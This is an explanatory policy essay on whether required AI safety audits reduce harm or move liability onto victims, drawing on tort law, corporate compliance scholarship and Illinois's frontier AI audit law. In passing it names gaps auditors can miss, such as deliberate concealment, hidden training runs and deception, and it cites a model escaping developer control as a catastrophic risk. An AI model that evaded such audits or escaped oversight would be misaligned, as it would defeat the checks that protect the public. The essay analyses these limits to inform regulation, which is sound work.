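# Do mandatory AI safety audits change who bears liability and residual risk?

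## How an audit can reduce a risk or move it to someone else

In an AI safety audit, an outside party checks an AI developer's practices or systems against a stated standard and reports the results. Illinois now requires such audits of the largest AI developers, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require them nationwide. The usual argument for audits is that an outsider who can see a company's tests and records may catch a dangerous flaw before it hurts anyone. Some flaws will still get through, and someone will bear the residual risk, which is the chance and size of the harm that remains after all safeguards and checks.

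Who bears a loss depends a good deal on liability, meaning a legal duty to pay for harm or to pay a penalty for breaking a rule. Suppose a company (the developer) trains an AI model, and an outside firm (the auditor, a term that here includes certifiers and other assessors) examines it. A payments firm (the deployer) builds an assistant on the model and offers it to the public. A customer (the user) tells the assistant to settle some bills, but because of a flaw nobody caught, it empties the account of a stranger (the bystander), who has no contract with any of the others. The bystander bears the loss unless the law, a contract or an insurance policy moves it to someone else. The state picks up part of what nobody else pays for, through public health care or disaster relief, for example.

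An audit can reduce risk by making harm less likely or less severe. It can also shift risk by changing who bears the loss, which does not in itself make the harm less likely or less severe. The two look similar to the developer because both lower the amount it expects to pay. Third parties benefit when risk is reduced but may be worse off when it is shifted.

### What a developer owes before any audit

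Most injury claims in the United States fall under tort law, the largely judge-made state law that lets injured people sue for compensation. Its default rule is negligence, which Choi (2024) sums up in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* as undue carelessness. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law recognises. She must prove that her claim is more likely true than not.

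*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers testing a model prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Duty is easy to establish here, since everyone owes reasonable care to the people they foreseeably put at risk. Breach depends on what a reasonably prudent developer would have done to contain the worm. Causation requires that the damage would not have happened but for the carelessness, and that the link between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. Broken machines count as damage, but lost profits on their own often do not because, as Choi notes, courts tend to leave purely economic losses to contract law.

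An audit would matter most in deciding whether a developer breached its duty of care. Courts treat a broken safety rule or an ignored industry standard as strong evidence of carelessness. But van der Merwe and colleagues write that, unless a legislature has said otherwise, courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. Following common practice isn't sufficient either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that sailed without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo lost for lack of one.

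Product liability is a second body of rules, and it can be easier for a plaintiff to use. It depends on whether a product was defective, and in its stricter forms the maker pays even if it took all due care, though Choi points out that in practice most of it has drifted back towards a test of what was reasonable. It is still unsettled whether product liability covers AI. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues reported that the most common answer was that it did not cover software unless the software came inside a physical product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a suit proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a teenager had used before his suicide. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the ruling the first of its kind. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025), the decision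 treats the app as a product so long as the defect lies in its design. The ruling let the claims proceed without deciding whether they were valid.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. Its filings in a group of consolidated suits describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review, and a court that accepted this description could end the product claims in those suits. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company argued in a Florida federal court in October 2026 that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product. Survivors and victims' families brought that case over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, so it is a clear example of bystanders suing a developer. They have since amended their claims, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too, according to *OpenAI Says Amended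 FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

Even without an audit law, victims bear part of the residual risk, because even a careless developer will not pay for all the harm its system helps cause. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Courts disagree about when a criminal's misuse of a product breaks the chain of causation. Cases take years, most of them settle, and a company that owes more than it owns (lawyers call it judgment-proof) cannot compensate its victims in full.

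Fines don't change that. A regulator's penalty goes to the government, while damages go to the person who was hurt, so a developer can pay a very large fine over an accident whose victims receive nothing. Fines can also apply when nobody is hurt. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody gets a ticket but owes no damages. An audit law that threatens fines for skipping the audit may well make developers more careful, but the fines don't compensate anyone who is injured.

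### What an auditor can and cannot conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what an audit of a leading AI company would involve. "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Auditors would get deep access to non-public information, which they would use to verify the company's claims about safety and security and to compare its systems and practices with the relevant standards. They would cover risks including deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, stolen model files and users' emotional dependence on chatbots, and would examine the company's computing hardware and internal decision-making as well as its models. Several contributors work at organisations that assess or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in promoting audits. The paper's list of what audits miss is more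 persuasive because it runs against that interest.

The list consists of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how far a sceptical outsider can rely on the findings. The costs are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
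| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy safety work; favourable test results picked out from the rest; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
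| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of yet |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and expected AAL-2 to become workable in the first half of the year. The upper two levels were not yet feasible. In the audits companies could buy at the time, auditors therefore largely accepted the company's statements without verifying them. A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding is useful, but it doesn't show that the company is safe. None of the paper's sample conclusions gives a probability of disaster.

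An audit can also be accurate about what it examined and still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The auditor may test the flagship product while a riskier internal model is outside the audit's scope, or the company may later switch on a new tool or loosen a filter, so that it runs a system nobody audited. Findings can become outdated within days or weeks. Financial auditing has long had what the paper calls an expectations gap, in which the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. If judges or juries believe the same about AI audits, a limited report could carry far more weight in a lawsuit than its author intended.

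### Four routes by which an audit moves a loss

An audit can change who bears a loss through the weight it carries in court, the auditor's own liability, contracts, and how people act differently once it exists.

Either side in a lawsuit can use an audit report as evidence. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to let companies document reasonable care before anything goes wrong. They add in a footnote that a favourable audit could help clear a developer and suggest that the blame lies elsewhere, for instance with the user. That is how the law should work if the developer really was careful and the user really was reckless. But an audit can also help a plaintiff. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from an agency of the US Commerce Department, observes that people harmed by AI systems often cannot prove the harm, or even recognise it, and that audits and similar disclosures can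 help them trace the cause. A report that flagged a weakness the developer then left alone would strengthen the plaintiff's case. So under the default rules, an audit could raise or lower the developer's share of liability.

A legislature can reduce an audited developer's liability by giving it a compliance defence, which lets a defendant use a passed audit to defeat or weaken a claim. A milder option is a rebuttable presumption of due care, which a court accepts as true until the plaintiff proves otherwise. Van der Merwe and colleagues grant that legislatures are entitled to do this but urge caution, since regulators can lag behind the technology or fall under the industry's influence, and lawsuits are a check on both. Brundage and colleagues think the case for a shield is strongest in a narrow set of cases, where a user knowingly misuses a system in a way that even best practice could not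 plausibly have prevented. They think a broad shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. The Future Society, a policy organisation whose comment NTIA quotes, uses the term "liability-washing" for companies commissioning audits to escape liability.

If auditors can be held liable for careless work, there is one more party who might pay for harm. NTIA left open whether auditors should answer for faulty audits only to the clients who hire them or also to the public. If they owe something to the public, part of the loss can move from victims (or from the developer) to the audit firm. The amount is limited because auditors are typically far smaller than the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors would sensibly turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an outside look. They favour a carefully limited legal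 protection for auditors who follow best practice. They also warn of a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of the audit. An injured bystander would then have nobody to sue except perhaps the deployer or the user.

Businesses use contracts to allocate losses among themselves before any dispute reaches court. A developer's terms may cap what it owes a deployer, or the deployer may obtain an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses or legal costs. Brundage and colleagues expect deployers to rely on shared audits in place of their own investigations, and a developer that passes an audit can argue that a customer who has seen the report should carry the remaining risk. Salesforce, in its comment to NTIA, already describes the choice of how to use its general AI tools as the customer's responsibility. Such terms can bind the companies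 and users who agreed to them. They cannot remove a bystander's claim, though they may determine which company finally pays it. NTIA cites the White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which called for a law to stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract.

The last route, changing behaviour, is the only one that can reduce the loss as well as move it. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them. Expecting an outside review may also lead a company to invest in safeguards earlier. But audits can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss, because a developer with a new legal defence has less to lose. A deployer that trusts the audit report may drop its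 own tests that would have caught what the auditor missed, leaving its customers to bear the added risk. Brundage and colleagues also claim that audits allow confident deployment in high-stakes settings. If they do, people will use the systems more, and the total harm could rise even while each use becomes safer.

### The arithmetic

Reduction and shifting come apart once one writes down who pays:

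Expected loss borne by party *i* = share borne by party *i* × probability of the harm × size of the harm

Each party's share of the loss is the fraction it can expect to pay in the end, after failed lawsuits, settlements and unpaid judgments, and the shares of all parties add up to 100%. A developer's share can therefore be well below 100% even where the law favors the victims.

In a hypothetical case, a $500 million harm has a 2% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $10 million. The developer bears 80% of it, or $8 million, and victims bear the other $2 million. A new law then requires an audit, which lowers the probability to 1.5%. The same law gives audited developers a defence in court, which cuts the developer's share of the expected loss to 40%.

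| | Before the audit | Audit, no new defence | Audit and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Developer's share | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Total expected loss | $10m | $7.5m | $7.5m |
| Developer bears | $8m | $6m | $3m |
| Victims bear | $2m | $1.5m | $4.5m |
| Developer's gain from removing one further percentage point of risk | $4m | $4m | $2m |

Total risk fell by a quarter, but the victims' burden more than doubled. The middle column separates the effect of the audit from that of the defence. Of the developer's $5 million saving, $2 million comes from the lower risk and $3 million from the defence, which shifts that amount to the victims. The audit alone would have left the victims $500,000 better off.

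If the defence cuts the developer's share to 40%, the audit would have to reduce the probability of harm by two thirds, to about 0.67%, to bring victims' expected loss back to the original $2 million. With the audit as it is, the developer's share could fall only from 80% to about 73% before victims were worse off.

The last row of the table shows the developer's incentive to take care. Cutting the probability of a $500 million harm by one percentage point reduces the total expected loss by $5 million. The developer saves $4 million of that if it bears 80% of the loss, but only $2 million if it bears 40%. Suppose the original 2% probability already depended on a safeguard that costs $3 million and keeps the probability one point lower than it would otherwise be. Before the law, the safeguard saved the developer more than it cost. With the defence in place it no longer does, and a developer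 that considered only its own costs would drop it. The probability would then rise from 1.5% to 2.5%, above the 2% before the audit, and the total expected loss would be $12.5 million. Whether this happens depends on whether the audit standard requires the safeguard and whether the auditor would notice its removal.

A fine could restore the incentive. If the developer also owed the government a $200 million penalty whenever the harm occurred, reducing the risk by one percentage point would again be worth $4 million to the developer, and it would keep the safeguard. Victims would still bear $4.5 million.

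If the auditor bore a tenth of the audited system's $7.5 million expected loss, its share would be $750,000, more than the highest fee that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a limited audit. The firm would have to raise its price, buy insurance if it were available, or decline the work.

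## Corporate compliance programmes: the argument that they shift risk

Long before anyone proposed auditing AI developers, lawyers argued about whether legally rewarding a company for carrying out checks makes it less careful, with corporate crime as their main example. Under US federal law, a company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit while acting for it, which is called vicarious liability. In its strict form, the rule applies however hard the company tried to prevent the crimes. Federal sentencing guidelines for organisations softened the consequences from 1 November 1991, and judges sentencing a company now consider whether it had an effective compliance programme, meaning the internal rules, training, monitoring and reporting lines it uses to prevent and detect crime among its staff.

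The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022), which writes the organizational sentencing guidelines, describes them as a "carrot and stick" approach that encourages companies to police themselves. Jackson and Grilli, in *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, count only two comprehensive amendments in the first 26 years. Companies run compliance programmes themselves, unlike outside audits, but the programmes are a useful precedent because the law offered companies a smaller penalty for having a process that was supposed to prevent harm.

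### What a programme takes off a fine

The current rules, in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), cover fraud, bribery, price-fixing and many other offences, but not environmental crime. The judge begins with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain, the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offence. The judge then works out a culpability score.

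| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 5 |
| Managers took part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it | +1 to +5, rising with the size of the company |
| Similar misconduct in the past ten years | +1 or +2 |
| Violation of a court order or of probation | +1 or +2 |
| Obstruction of justice | +3 |
| Effective compliance programme | −3 |
| Self-reporting, cooperation or acceptance of responsibility | −1 to −5 |

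The score determines two multipliers, which are applied to a base fine to give the lowest and highest recommended fines. At a score of 5 the multipliers are 1 and 2, so a company with a base fine of $10 million faces $10–20 million. An effective programme lowers the score to 2, where the multipliers are 0.4 and 0.8, which reduces the range by 60% to $4–8 million.

To earn the three points, a company needs written standards, board oversight with a named senior person in charge, care in choosing whom it trusts with authority, and training. It also needs monitoring, a safe way for staff to report suspicions, consistent incentives and discipline, and a proper response when it finds a crime. It must reassess its risks periodically. A crime does not necessarily disqualify the programme, but an unreasonable delay in telling the authorities does. A senior executive's involvement usually disqualifies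 it too, unless the programme caught the crime first, the company reported it promptly, and the staff who run the programme report directly to the board and had no part in the crime.

Reporting a crime can reduce a company's fine more than having a compliance programme does. A company that starts with a culpability score of 5 and earns the full five points for self-reporting drops to zero, where the range on a $10 million base fine is $500,000 to $2 million. Subtracting three more points for a programme doesn't lower that range further. For such a company, the programme is valuable mainly because it may find the crime while there is still time to report it.

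The discount reduces the fine but not restitution, which is the money a court orders a convicted company to pay its victims. The company's payments go to restitution first, and the court must reduce a fine that would prevent the company from paying restitution. So a smaller fine costs the government money but takes nothing directly from identifiable victims. Victims of widespread harm have less protection, because some restitution statutes allow a court to decline to order restitution when there are too many victims or their losses are too hard to work out.

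Judges almost never give convicted organisations a discount for having a compliance programme. Watnik (2023), citing the Commission's thirtieth-anniversary review, reports that 10.4% of convicted organisations had a programme, but only 11, or 0.5%, received a lower score for it.

### Laufer's paradox

Few companies get the discount, yet companies spend heavily on these programmes. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, argues that the main benefit comes earlier, when a prosecutor decides whether to charge the company at all. Laufer, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, says companies buy enough compliance to shift criminal blame from themselves to individual employees, which leaves them with less reason to prevent crime. The paradox is that programmes meant to reduce corporate crime may lead to more crime by employees. He limits the argument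 to criminal liability, and his evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

Laufer thinks companies buy compliance as a kind of insurance, and he quotes a compliance officer who makes the same comparison. He also cites marketing material that sells programmes as a cheap way to reduce legal risk, and a survey in which 78% of respondents named legal protection as the main benefit of an ethics code. This is good evidence of how lawyers and consultants sold compliance, but weaker evidence of why companies bought it. He supports the narrower claim that companies buy only the minimum that will shift liability with a cost curve he labels hypothetical, and he concedes in a footnote that it would be unfair to say only a few companies do more.

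He also grants that compliance lacks most features of real insurance, including an insurer and a fund to pay claims. He compares buying a programme to a homeowner buying a fire extinguisher. The comparison is awkward for his argument because a fire extinguisher reduces the damage from a fire, and a programme bought for selfish reasons may likewise prevent crime.

The claim that compliance lowers a company's exposure has the most support. A senior Justice Department official said that the case for prosecuting a company weakens if it promptly discloses wrongdoing, repays the government and disciplines the employees responsible. One lawyer warned companies that they could not make any headway with a prosecutor without a programme. As further evidence, Laufer notes that only four of the 220 organisations sentenced under the guidelines in 1997 were publicly traded. Over five years, about 96% of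 those sentenced were privately held firms with fewer than fifty employees.

Those figures fit his account, but they don't show that programmes kept the large companies out of court. Large companies can also afford better lawyers, and Laufer notes that prosecutors hesitate to indict a company when many other people depend on it. He also warns that the Commission's data are incomplete. Programmes also differed from insurance in that prosecutors were willing to spare companies that had none if they promised to set one up, whereas insurers don't usually cover a loss that has already happened.

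Laufer then argues that blame moves down to employees. Companies have a reason to want this, because the involvement of senior people adds points to the culpability score and usually forfeits the programme credit. A company therefore gains by showing that a "wayward" employee acted alone. Lawyers call handing such employees to prosecutors "flipping", and Laufer quotes practitioners who recommend it. He also cites a 1997 *Wall Street Journal* report that companies under investigation were increasingly turning on their employees to win leniency.

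Laufer's numbers are less convincing. He supports the trend with a chart of federal prosecutions for embezzlement, fraud, forgery and counterfeiting between 1988 and 1993. But an embezzler usually steals from the employer, and a counterfeiter may have no employer, so an increase in such cases wouldn't show that companies were passing on blame for their own crimes. In the 1997 sentencing data, 344 individuals were convicted over the same conduct as 162 organisations, and 143 of those individuals were owners or officers. The firms were mostly small, and the people who ran them were often blamed too. Laufer's argument is about large companies, which rarely appear in the data.

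The argument barely covers losses moving to anyone outside the company. The outsiders in it are mainly insurers, which reimburse companies for losses caused by dishonest employees. Customers and bystanders are not included among those who bear the losses.

The last step in Laufer's argument is moral hazard, an idea from insurance economics. He infers that a company shielded from blame will take less care. To show that programmes often achieve little, he cites surveys of employees. In one covering 1,694 large and medium-sized US firms, 27% of respondents said their organisation knowingly broke the law at least sometimes, and only 37% of employees felt comfortable reporting misconduct. In another, covering 203 large companies, 86% of employees called their company's code of conduct legalistic and ineffective.

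These surveys suggest that many codes are weak, but they cannot show that legal protection made companies less careful. Showing that would require comparing the same companies before and after they gained the protection, or similar companies with and without it. The number of prosecutions would not show it either because, as Laufer acknowledges, closer monitoring uncovers more offences.

His own predictions are also milder than the paradox suggests. He sorts companies by how much they spend on compliance and by whether senior managers quietly tolerate lawbreaking, which he calls "winking". He expects little crime where managers do not wink, whatever the company spends. Where managers do wink, he expects the most crime at companies that spend little and a moderate amount at companies that spend a lot. If he is right, moral hazard may reduce the benefit of compliance spending but does not eliminate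 it.

### Cosmetic compliance and what judges can see

A compliance programme can shift risk even if it doesn't change how careful a company is, as long as the law rewards the company for having it. Krawiec made this case in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). She points out that US law reduces or removes liability for companies with "effective" internal compliance structures in many fields, including tort, employment discrimination, securities and environmental law. These rules presumably rest on the assumption that such structures reduce misconduct. Krawiec finds little evidence that they do and a growing body of evidence that they don't deter it, and she suggests that they may be largely window dressing.

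Her argument covers more than Laufer's because it includes civil claims, where the injured person may lose compensation. In the earlier example of a 2% chance of a $500 million harm, suppose the audit leaves the risk unchanged but gives the developer a defence that cuts its share of the loss from 80% to 40%. The total expected loss stays at $10 million, but the victims' part rises from $2 million to $6 million, even though nobody is taking less care.

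Harassment law has a defence of this kind, which the US Supreme Court gave employers in 1998 in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* for some claims over a hostile working environment. The defence applies if the employer took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee did not make reasonable use of the protection on offer. An employee who loses on this ground receives no damages on the claim. Laufer wondered how soon most employers would have a standard compliance package against such claims, and how courts would then judge whether the packages worked.

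Judges can easily check whether an employer has a policy, a complaints procedure and a training course, but will find it much harder to tell whether these measures have prevented any harassment. More calls to an ethics hotline, for example, could mean that staff trust the hotline, that misconduct is increasing, or both. A judge who can't tell whether the measures work may defer to the employer's arrangements.

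But judges don't always defer. In Laufer's sentencing figures, three companies offered evidence of compliance procedures in 1994 and three more in 1995, and the courts found all of them inadequate. In 1997, courts accepted only one convicted company's programme as effective. Laufer is more worried about prosecutors, who make most of their decisions out of public view and have no agreed way to measure whether a programme works. He would prefer that sentencing judges assess programmes or that the authorities agree on specific criteria.

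### Why companies may need a reward for policing themselves

One alternative to rewarding compliance programmes is to hold companies strictly liable. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares that approach with rules that reduce a company's liability if it has a compliance programme or reports wrongdoing. A drawback of strict liability is that a company that monitors its staff will uncover crimes that nobody else would have found, and then has to pay for them.

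Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a company's employees will commit a crime that does $10 million of harm, and that a quarter of such crimes are detected, so the company has a 5% chance of conviction. It can buy a paper programme for $100,000 a year, which changes nothing, or a working programme for $200,000 a year. The working programme halves the chance of a crime to 10% but doubles the share detected to 50%, so the chance of conviction is still 5%. The company's fine is $10 million, or $4 million if it gets credit for having a programme. The last three columns show the company's expected fine plus the cost of the programme.

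| | Expected harm to others | No credit | Credit for any programme | Credit only for a working programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | $2m | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Paper programme | $2m | $600,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Working programme | $1m | $700,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

A company that considered only its own costs would buy neither programme if there were no credit. It would buy the paper programme if any programme earned the credit, and the working programme if only that one did. (Restitution of $10 million would add $500,000 to every figure in the last three columns without changing their order.) Abolishing the credit would therefore remove the company's reason to buy either programme. Rewarding self-policing makes sense here only if someone can distinguish a working programme from a paper one.

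Raising the fine alone doesn't help. With a flat fine of $40 million, the company expects to pay $2 million in fines with or without the working programme, which costs another $200,000. Arlen and Kraakman want companies to keep a substantial residual liability, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. In this example, that would be $40 million without a working programme and $20 million with one. The company's expected fine would then equal the average harm it causes, and the working programme would be its cheapest option, at $1.2 million including the programme's cost.

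The guidelines' discount is much more generous than that. Even after adding $10 million in restitution to the reduced fine, the company with the working programme would pay $700,000 on average for $1 million of expected harm. The case for rewarding self-policing therefore justifies a reward only up to a limit. Laufer has a different complaint, that scholars who compare liability rules tend to ignore how strategically companies respond to them.

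### When a programme's records count against the company

Unlike insurance, which pays out after a loss, a compliance programme can make the company's position worse, because monitoring produces reports and emails that show what managers knew and when. Under the guidelines, a manager who knows of an offence and takes no reasonable steps to stop it has "condoned" it.

A compliance programme can leave a company facing a larger fine than it would without one if a senior executive ignores what the programme reports. Suppose a company has more than 5,000 employees, a base fine of $10 million and a programme that would otherwise earn the credit, so it faces a fine of $4–8 million. If a senior executive receives a report of the crime through the programme and does nothing, the company gains five points for the executive's conduct and loses the three-point credit. Its score is then 10, and the range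 is $20–40 million. If the company had no programme and no senior person knew of the crime, the range would be $10–20 million.

Executives can't protect the company by avoiding the reports, because the guidelines treat deliberate ignorance the same as condoning the offence. But a company still has a reason to avoid thorough monitoring, because without it the company may never receive the warning signs that would make its ignorance deliberate.

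Some states have dealt with this by granting a privilege to companies' environmental audit reports, which lets companies keep the reports out of evidence. The privilege may encourage companies to look for problems, but it also takes away evidence that an injured person could have used. The Environmental Protection Agency took another approach in a 1995 policy described by Laufer. If a company found a violation through a voluntary audit, promptly disclosed it and quickly corrected it, the agency would waive the part of the penalty that reflected the seriousness of the violation, but not the part that reflected the company's economic gain.

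Few convicted companies reported their own crimes. The share was 1.8% in 1994, 3.7% in 1995 and zero in 1996. These figures probably understate how often companies report themselves, since prosecutors may well have decided not to charge those that did.

### What would have to hold for required outside audits

The part of Laufer's argument about blaming employees doesn't easily apply to AI audits. An AI accident may not involve a crime, and vicarious liability is much better established in tort law than in criminal law. If an engineer's carelessness injures a bystander, the developer generally can't escape the claim by blaming the engineer. So the argument holds only if audits strongly influence the outcome of lawsuits, or at least discourage people from suing.

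The developer would also need some control over how much checking it gets. A company designs its own compliance programme and can stop spending once it has enough to satisfy a prosecutor. A law that requires an outside audit sets a minimum, which makes this harder. But if the auditor only checks whether the developer followed its own safety rules, the developer can still write rules that are easy to follow. It also has some control if it chooses and pays the auditor.

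The argument applies to audits only if courts and regulators cannot tell a good audit result from an empty one. Outside audits differ most from internal programmes on this point, because a competent outsider could supply the evidence of effectiveness that Laufer said prosecutors lacked. A thorough audit would therefore be closer to his remedy than to the problem he describes, but a shallow one would not. The limited audits that Brundage and colleagues describe can miss gaps between a company's documents and its practice, so they could miss that a programme exists only on paper. If a court gave such an audit full credit, the developer would be in the same position as the company in the table that earns a discount for any programme.

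Moral hazard would also require the developer to cut back on safety after passing an audit, without being caught at the next one. Frequent audits and penalties for misleading the auditor make that difficult. Surveys of staff opinion couldn't establish whether developers were doing this. A better test would compare developers' spending on safeguards and their number of serious incidents before and after a passed audit starts to reduce their liability.

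Making the audit compulsory also changes the case for rewarding it. The guidelines' three-point credit does not exclude programmes that the law requires. The U.S. Sentencing Commission deleted a separate policy statement on mandatory programmes in November 2025. A company that ignores the standards in a government regulation has a weaker claim to the credit, and a court must put a convicted company on probation if it lacks a programme the law required.

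Arlen and Kraakman argue that the reward gets a company to look for problems it would rather not find. If a law already requires the search and punishes a developer that skips it, a further cut in liability just for having been audited produces little extra care. The case is stronger for rewarding a developer that reports a problem the auditor would have missed, since the audit requirement alone gives it no reason to volunteer the information. The sentencing guidelines already give more credit for disclosure, with up to five points for a company that reports itself and three for having a programme.

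## Illinois: a required audit and no rule on liability

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, so they will have less choice about being checked than companies have had over their compliance programmes. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement on 6 July 2026 as part of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). No other American state has one. The Act sets fines for developers that break it but doesn't settle who pays when an audited system hurts someone, so courts will have to decide that under existing law.

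### Which developers and which harms

The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) gives Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

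Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it handles risks from using the model internally.

A risk counts as catastrophic here only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that without meaningful human oversight carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or that escapes the control of its developer or user.

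The harms in the chatbot suits described earlier fall well outside that definition, and so does the emptied bank account in the opening example. The auditor has no duty to look for such harms, so the audit will probably matter in court mainly after a disaster.

### What the auditor has to check

Law firms disagree about the scope of the audit. Cooley describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act, as do Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Wilson Sonsini limit it to the framework requirements. The statute's wording is "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, and DLA Piper reads it that way in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

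Section 10 contains the framework rules. It also requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Section 15 requires developers to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and section 20 contains the whistleblower protections. So the auditor would check whether the developer has a process for identifying incidents, because the framework must describe one, but wouldn't have to check whether the developer reported incidents on time.

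Such an audit measures a developer mostly against its own promises. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor checks whether the developer followed its published framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate. If a framework promises two weeks of bioweapons testing before each release, the auditor checks that this testing took place but doesn't have to judge whether two weeks is enough. The Center adds that several existing frameworks are too vague to audit, with commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

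The ban on misleading statements could widen the audit. A developer may violate it by publicly describing its safeguards against catastrophic misuse as strong when its own tests show otherwise. An auditor who covered all of section 10 would compare the developer's public statements with its test results.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict taking notes, copying and keeping documents. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily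 need access to people.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, pays it, and decides whether to hire it again the next year. The auditor needs no licence, but it must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

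The lead auditor signs a report on whether the developer has substantially complied. The report must describe any material deviations, give the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the report. The developer has 30 days after receiving it to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

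The developer can redact the report where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It can't redact a finding merely because the finding is embarrassing or would help a plaintiff. The statute provides only for the state to receive the redacted version, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted one. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* differs from the statute in saying that the full report goes to the state.

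### Fines, private suits and the auditor's own liability

A developer that skips the audit, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the money goes into a state fund. For the smallest company in scope, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit of moderate depth would cost at least $1 million, so the fine for a first missed audit would be no more than the cost of such an audit.

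An injured person can't sue over a violation of the Act itself, because section 25 rules out any reading that creates a private right of action. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026) reported that amendments clarified that the bill created no civil liability. But section 30 preserves every right and remedy under existing law, so the same person can still sue for negligence or under product liability law.

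The Act has no rule on what an auditor owes to anyone. Its penalties for defective audits and reports apply only to developers, so the state can't use them against a firm that signs a careless report. The Act doesn't give auditors immunity either. A developer could sue its auditor for breach of contract, but a bystander would first have to persuade a court that the auditor owed a duty to strangers. The Act also doesn't expressly stop a developer from indemnifying its auditor or agreeing to cap the auditor's liability, so the two companies can redistribute that risk by contract.

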